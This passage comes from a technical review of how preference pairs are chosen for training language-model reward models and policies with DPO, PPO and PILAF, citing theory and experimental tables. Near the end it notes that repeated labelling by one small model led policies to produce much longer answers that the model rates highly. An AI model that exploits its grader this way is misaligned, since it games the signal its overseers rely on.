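A wide margin of error doesn't always matter. If the estimated gap between two responses is 3 and could be off by 2, the first response is better even in the worst case. If the gap is 0.2 and could be off by 0.8, the ranking is open, although the margin is narrower. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore pick the pair with the largest value of

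margin of error − |estimated gap|.

The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.6. Among the three answers about the sky, this rule picks A and B, the only two whose ranges overlap. The largest-variance rule picked B and C, whose order was already clear at that level of confidence.

Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than a method that shrinks every margin of error equally. Suppose a reward model has to learn d separate preferences, all strong except one of strength ε. The equal-shrinking method needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it keeps collecting labels for preferences the model has already learned. Their rule needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

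The experiments used Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and a frozen Gemma 2 2B model with a trainable last layer. Each round revealed the existing human labels for 50 pairs, and results were averaged over 50 runs. The model predicted held-out labels more accurately when trained on pairs chosen by the rule than on pairs chosen by any of five other methods, including random selection. A method that used only overall uncertainty did well early but then stopped improving. Another, which chose the closest pairs, caught up after a slow start.

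The resulting reward models also picked better answers from eight samples, according to two other reward models, although some of the gains could be due to chance. Zhao and Jun leave open how much this would improve a trained policy. Their rule excludes a pair from further labeling once its winner is clear, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much better the winner is.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) identifies a flaw in methods that steer the policy towards uncertain responses and then compare two of its samples. Suppose there are three possible responses, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. If the method measures uncertainty relative to the good response, and that response hasn't come up yet, the policy favours the two bad ones because their rewards relative to the good one are uncertain.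 Comparing the two bad responses with each other doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, Li and Yan's bound implies at least a 16% chance that the policy stays well below the best for about 11,000 rounds. Always including a response from the starting model doesn't solve this. If that model is poor, the current policy wins nearly every comparison, so the labels carry little information. Li and Yan propose comparing one response from the current policy with one from the previous version, and prove that this avoids the exponentially long delays. Their proof covers a fixed list of possible responses to a single prompt, a far simpler setting than a language model.

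### Changing how the policy samples

A team can also make pairs more informative without an ensemble or a large pool, by altering the sampling itself. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, draw half of the pairs from the policy in the ordinary way. For the other half, they take one response from each of two modified versions of the policy. If h is the current policy's score for a possible next token and h₀ is the starting model's, the two versions use the scores

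(1 + β)h − βh₀ and (1 − β)h + βh₀.

The first version exaggerates the changes training has made so far, and the second partly undoes them. With β = 0.1, a token whose score has risen from 1 to 3 gets 3.2 in the first version and 2.8 in the second. An annotator who compares a response from each version is therefore judging whether the policy should go further in its current direction or back a little.

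The policy is affected by the error in the reward difference between two responses, but training with the Bradley-Terry loss corrects the error in the predicted probability that one is preferred. This second error is about p(1 − p) times as large as the first, where p is the predicted probability, so the loss gives too little weight to pairs with a clear predicted winner. In its exact form, the new sampling scheme multiplies each pair's frequency by an amount proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], which cancels this factor. The multiplier for a pair with a predicted split of 90 to 10 is 2.8 times that for an even pair. Feng and colleagues prove that training on data sampled this way moves the policy, to a first approximation, in the direction that most improves the true reward minus the penalty.

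They tested a simplified version on Llama 3.1 8B, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated labeller. The table shows the results after a second round of DPO. The rewards are negative only because their zero point is arbitrary.

| How the pairs were sampled | Reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary samples | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of eight, by DPO's implied reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
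| One from the current policy, one from the starting model | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| *PILAF* | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

*PILAF* reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training, and so with about 40% fewer labels. It also reached a higher reward than ordinary sampling (−6.42 against −7.11) when the team collected new labels at every training step. Generating a pair takes three passes through a model on average, compared with two for ordinary sampling and eight for picking from eight samples. The method can't help in the first round, when the current policy and the starting model are the same. The model that labelled the pairs also graded the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the policy's answers.

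*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains a second model to write the opposing response, aiming to make the ensemble disagree. The main policy learns to avoid responses on which the ensemble is easy to exploit.

### Costs and human annotators

Active selection reduces the number of labels needed but takes more computing time. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating 30 responses to each prompt took 600 GPU hours and running the selection loop took 32. This computing costs little compared with 60,000 human comparisons, but a team that labels with a cheap judging model may save little. With Google DeepMind's method, an annotator in a live conversation would also have to wait for sixteen samples at every turn.

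Both teams updated their ensembles after every 64 labels, which was practical because a simulated labeller supplies labels instantly. With a vendor that delivers weekly, a team has to send out thousands of pairs before the first labels come back. Picking them all by uncertainty alone would waste labels, since many may be uncertain for the same reason. If the ensemble's training data contains no poems, every prompt with a poem among its candidate responses will rank highly, though a few dozen labels might be enough to remove that uncertainty. The team would need to limit how many similar pairs go into each batch.

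Very little of this evidence comes from people labelling pairs that an algorithm chose for them. Zhao and Jun used human labels, but people had made those comparisons years earlier. Both large studies used simulated labellers, and the judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* agreed with human annotators on only 62.7% of comparisons in a separate check. A simulated labeller doesn't get tired, and it applies the same standard to strange responses as to ordinary ones. If people overlook the differences in pairs on which an ensemble's models disagree, the saving will be smaller with human annotators than in simulation.

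The members of an ensemble can also agree and be wrong. In both large studies, they shared one language model's internal representation and learned from the same labels. If those labels favor responses that open with a summary, every member may overrate such responses, and the variance will be low on the pairs that could correct the error. A team can guard against this by choosing part of every batch at random. The random pairs may expose mistakes that all the members share. They also provide a fair test set, because accuracy on pairs selected for their difficulty is a poor guide to accuracy on typical ones. The team can also train one reward model on the random pairs and another on an equal number of selected pairs to check whether the selection is worth the effort.

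## When the pairs train the policy directly

A reward model can score any response the policy generates, including kinds that no annotator has compared. DPO trains the policy only on the labelled pairs, so which of its habits training can correct depends on where the responses in those pairs came from.

As a reminder, the DPO loss for one pair is

−log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)), where r̂(y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

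The "implicit reward" r̂ measures how much more probable training has made a response. Each training step moves the policy's parameters in the direction

β × σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) × [∇log π(chosen|x) − ∇log π(rejected|x)].

The σ factor sets the size of the step. It is 0.5 at the start, when both implicit rewards are zero, and shrinks towards 0 as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. The formula includes only the two responses in the pair. PPO instead trains on the policy's own samples, so it most often adjusts the answers the policy writes most often.

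### When the data omit a common answer

Suppose the starting policy gives one of three answers to the question about the blue sky. It writes A, which is correct, 20% of the time; B, which attributes the color to the sea, 10% of the time; and C, which is confident, well formatted and badly wrong, 70% of the time. The real rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and −3. A team trains the policy on comparisons of other models' answers, which include A and B but never C. Let β be 1.

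People pick A over B 73% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's implicit rewards also predict 73%, which happens when the policy writes A about 5.4 times as often as B. The loss doesn't limit how often the policy writes C.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.69 | −1.90 |
| Best policy under the penalty | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.58 | 0.65 |
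| DPO with a separate score for each answer | 30% | 6% | 64% | 0.58 | −1.62 |
| A policy that writes C more often | 4% | 1% | 95% | 0.58 | −2.81 |

The last three policies fit the labels equally well. If each answer had its own adjustable score, training would end at the third row, because every step would raise A's score and lower B's by the same amount without changing C's. C's share would fall slightly only because the three shares must add up to 100%.

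Sampling the pairs from the starting policy would expose the problem, because 42% of pairs would compare C with A or B, and people would reject C in at least 95% of those comparisons. Another 49% would contain C twice and provide no preference information.

Running PPO with a reward model trained on the original labels might not help, because those labels put no limit on C's score. If the reward model scored C as highly as A, the policy would keep producing C. Fresh samples correct a bad answer only if the labeller or reward model scores it accurately.

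### How much the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse this problem in terms of coverage, which describes how well the data represent the responses a policy might write. They assume that the pairs come from the starting model and look for a number M such that

π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ≤ M for every prompt and response.

"Global" coverage requires this for every possible policy, including one that always gives the same strange answer. "Local" coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. The local M is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

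Let ε be the learned reward's average squared error on responses like those in the data. Song and colleagues prove that the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times M√ε. The bound uses the global M for DPO and the local M for online reinforcement learning, provided the reward model's scores are bounded.

The difference comes from the penalty for moving away from the starting model. PPO calculates it on the policy's current samples, so a policy that drifts towards responses the starting model rarely produced is penalized immediately. DPO applies the penalty only through the responses in the pairs.

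Song and colleagues' counterexample also has three responses, but the starting model writes only A and B. Suppose DPO learns implicit rewards for both that are 0.05 too low. The difference between the rewards is still right, so the loss doesn't change. With β = 0.1, both probabilities are e^(−0.5), or 0.61, times what they should be. The remaining 39% goes to C, a response the starting model never writes and nobody has checked. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the drift would be less extreme, but it can still occur.

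To limit the drift, Song and colleagues developed HyPO, which adds PPO's penalty to the DPO loss and calculates it on fresh samples from the policy, with no new labels. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5%, and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 30.7%. So fresh responses can help even without labels. HyPO still did worse than PPO on summaries, so the penalty probably doesn't explain all of online training's advantage.

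Coverage also matters less when a model can generalise. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 shared features, Song and colleagues trained DPO on comparisons of only 50 of them. DPO still raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50. In a second simulation, the responses had no features in common, and DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses even though their rewards could be arbitrarily bad. In the sky example, marking B down might therefore also lower the probability of C if both make the same mistake about the sea. If C's mistake is different, the policy can learn much less about C from that comparison.

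Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, examine how coverage changes over several rounds. The first batch moves the policy towards the best one, so its next samples cover the best policy's responses better and the next labels are more informative. To get within ε of the best policy's parameters, where ε now measures distance, offline DPO needs on the order of

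M/ε² labels.

On-policy DPO needs about M log(R/ε) labels, or R²/ε² if that is larger, where R limits how far the best policy is from the starting one. With M = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and R = 5, it needs about 39,000 labels, compared with 1,000,000 for offline DPO, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Both methods need a first batch of roughly M labels, so a poor starting model still requires many labels even with on-policy sampling. The analysis also suggests making the first and last batches the largest, the first because coverage is poor and the last because the final corrections must be precise.

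These proofs assume that a fixed set of known features determines the policy and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Under the same assumptions, Kim and colleagues show that two rounds are enough if half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed set designed to vary the features widely. Designing the fixed set requires considering every possible response to every prompt, which is impossible for a language model. The result still gives some theoretical support for mixing sources.

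### Early evidence for fresh pairs

Experiments favoured online training before this theory existed. Song and colleagues cite *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, a 2024 paper in which Tang and colleagues tested a range of explanations for the gap and concluded that on-policy sampling was indispensable.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when on-policy sampling helps by comparing reinforcement learning, DPO-like methods and imitation of preferred responses on toy problems and full language models. On-policy sampling helped most when the best responses were unlikely under the starting model. If those responses were already likely, offline imitation could work well. Methods that actively lower the probability of bad responses also beat plain imitation, and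 combining them with on-policy sampling improved results further.

In the reinforcement-learning methods studied, a reward model trained on the same offline pairs available to DPO scored the fresh responses. This scoring applied existing preference information to the policy's current responses, but added no new information about what people prefer.

In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how many offline pairs one fresh pair could replace. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO on public pairs, then trained one of the resulting models further on pairs of its own responses. For each prompt in this second stage, the model wrote five responses, and PairRM picked the best and worst. The chat scores below are win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo on 500 difficult requests, judged by GPT-4o. The other column shows the average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

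| Training pairs | Chat | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 54.7 |
| 10,000 offline | 12.7 | 55.3 |
| 10,000 offline, then 5,000 online | 13.4 | 55.3 |
| 10,000 offline, then 10,000 online | 14.6 | 55.3 |
| 100,000 offline | 14.9 | 56.0 |

The 10,000 online pairs improved chat performance about as much as 90,000 extra offline pairs. They did not improve knowledge or reasoning, and Yu and colleagues suggest that a model is unlikely to learn new facts or skills from its own responses.

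The source of the responses explains only part of the saving. About two thirds of the offline pairs came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Reddit summaries, while the online prompts all came from UltraFeedback, which is closer to the chat test. Each online pair also had the widest gap among five responses, by PairRM's scoring. With 500 requests, the chat scores have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the test can't establish exactly how many offline pairs it takes to match one online pair.

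### Two rounds in four orders

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* compares the two sources more directly. The researchers trained each model with DPO for two rounds, using either outside pairs or the model's own pairs in each round, which makes four possible sequences. The outside pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the model's own pairs, they sampled two responses from the current policy to each of the same prompts. PairRM labelled both sets of pairs.

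The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. The last four columns show results after the second round.

| Model | Start | Outside once | Own once | Outside, outside | Outside, own | Own, outside | Own, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
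| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from its own pairs as from outside ones, and it did best with two rounds of its own pairs. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from outside pairs in the first round, but four times as much from its own pairs in the second. Zephyr scored 11 points higher when it trained on outside pairs first and its own second than when the order was reversed.

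The two orders don't use exactly the same data. Zephyr's own pairs came from a model with a win rate of 20.8% when the outside data came first and 8.1% when it came second. Part of the benefit of starting with outside data is that the policy then writes better responses for the next round.

For the three weakest models, outside pairs beat the model's own pairs from every starting point. Most of the differences are small, though. With 805 test prompts and a win rate around 6%, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, so the consistent result across all nine comparisons is better evidence than any single one.

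Llama was the only one of the five models that had already been through preference training. It was also the largest and began with by far the highest win rate, so the experiment can't show which of these three differences made its own pairs useful.

The results for weak models seem to conflict with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that on-policy sampling helps most when good responses are unlikely. Different sampling schedules may explain this. The reinforcement-learning methods that Tajwar and colleagues studied keep drawing new samples during training, so a slightly better response can become common and later samples can improve on it. In the two-round experiment, each model wrote only two responses per prompt before a whole round of training, so when both were poor, the "chosen" response was poor too.

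### Testing the two-stage explanation

The paper explains these results by dividing training into two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the policy rarely writes good answers and needs diverse outside pairs to learn what the labeller prefers. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", it already writes good answers and benefits more from high-quality pairs, usually ones it generated.

To separate these qualities from the source of the responses, the researchers had Llama 3 8B Instruct write a third set of pairs for training Zephyr. GPT-4 Turbo preferred Llama's responses to UltraFeedback's chosen ones 58.8% of the time, after adjusting for length, but the pairs were less diverse by the paper's measure. The table shows how many points each set added to Zephyr's win rate.

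| Source of the pairs | From the start | After a round of outside pairs |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 | 12.5 |

At the start, Llama's pairs helped no more than Zephyr's own, even though Llama was a much better model. This supports the claim that quality isn't enough in the first stage. In the second round, both sets beat UltraFeedback, which fits the claim about the second stage. But Zephyr's own pairs still produced a gain four points larger than Llama's, so on-policy data may have an advantage beyond quality.

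The paper measures diversity as the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. That difference can be large just because one response is longer, since every extra token lowers a response's total probability. UltraFeedback's pairs, which match a top-rated response with a lower-rated one, probably also have a wider quality gap than two samples from Llama. The diversity that helped Zephyr at first may therefore have been partly a clearer difference in quality.

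UltraFeedback's gain in the second round may also have been small because Zephyr had already trained on the same pairs. The paper describes only one set of outside pairs, so Zephyr seems to have used them in both rounds. When Zephyr trained on its own pairs first, and UltraFeedback was still new to it, UltraFeedback added 8.5 points.

To predict which source will work better, the researchers take two responses from the policy and two from the outside data for each prompt. They use PairRM to compare each policy response with each outside response, which gives four comparisons per prompt. If the policy's responses win more than half of the comparisons, the rule is to use the policy's own pairs. A check on 2,000 prompts takes about 3% of the computing needed for one round of training.

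The rule picked the better source for 14 of the 15 starting points in the DPO experiments. Llama's responses won 62% to 69% of comparisons, Zephyr's won 40% at the start and 66% after outside training, and those of the three weakest models always won less than half. The rule was wrong only for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs. Zephyr's responses then won 58% of PairRM's comparisons, but further training on outside pairs added 8.5 points, while training on its own added 5.5. When GPT-4 Turbo compared the same two sets of responses with an adjustment for length, Zephyr's won 46%, and the rule would have been correct with that win rate.

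The researchers also tried SLiC-HF, which also trains directly on pairs. The rule again worked in most cases, but it failed for Llama after a round of training on outside pairs. Llama's responses won 66% of comparisons, yet training on its own pairs cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. The check seems useful for choosing where to start, but a team still has to test the policy after each round.

### Adding a few of the policy's own mistakes

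A team can also mix the sources within a round. Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same and replaced the rejected response in some pairs with one from the policy being trained, Tulu 3 8B SFT. They did this with the chosen response being the best of five available responses, and again with it being the second-worst.

| Chosen response | Pairs with the policy's own rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 | School mathematics | TruthfulQA |
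|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Best of five | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Best of five | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Second-worst of five | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Second-worst of five | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Second-worst of five | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

Changing one pair in ten added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen responses were good, but only 1.9 when they were poor. Changing two in ten added nothing further. The improvement fits the three-answer example, where the most useful missing comparison was between a good answer and the policy's usual mistake. However, the score on TruthfulQA fell.

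Pan and colleagues did not test mixtures with more than 20% on-policy data because they expected training to become unstable. In a separate experiment, they paired the same best responses with rejected ones that the policy generated throughout training. This gave 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for fine-tuning only on the best responses. Results on the other benchmarks were also close.

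The two methods are so similar for a mathematical reason. When β is small, the σ factor in each DPO step stays near one half. Probabilities add up to 1, so if y is a random sample from the current policy, the average of ∇log π(y|x) is zero. Pushing down random samples from the policy therefore has almost no effect on average, and the policy learns mostly from the push towards the chosen responses, which in this set-up are good responses from outside the policy.

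The cancellation depends on the rejected responses being random samples from the current policy. Using the policy's worst answers as the rejected responses avoids the cancellation, because training then pushes against particular mistakes instead of everything the policy writes. Such a mixture still needs good chosen responses, which have to come from another source if the policy can't write them.

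### What a cheap label costs

Reward models or ranking models labeled the fresh responses in all these DPO experiments, which made a second round cheap. PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters and can label tens of thousands of new pairs with no wait for annotators. A team that relies on human annotators may get outside pairs with free public labels, but it has to pay for labels on every new batch of the policy's own responses. Ten thousand online pairs could then cost more than 100,000 offline pairs.

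Repeated labelling by one model also trains the policy to produce answers that model rates highly. In the two-round experiment, Zephyr's average answer grew from 824 characters to 1,903 after training on outside pairs, and to 2,575 after a further round on its own pairs. Some of the extra length may have been useful, and the win rates adjust for it, but the *AIPO* experiments, which also used PairRM, had the same problem with length.

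A team that can't afford human judgements for the whole training set could still use them for the check it uses to choose between outside pairs and its own. With one comparison on each of 400 prompts, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish Zephyr's initial 40% from an even split, but a result like 46% would need more comparisons.
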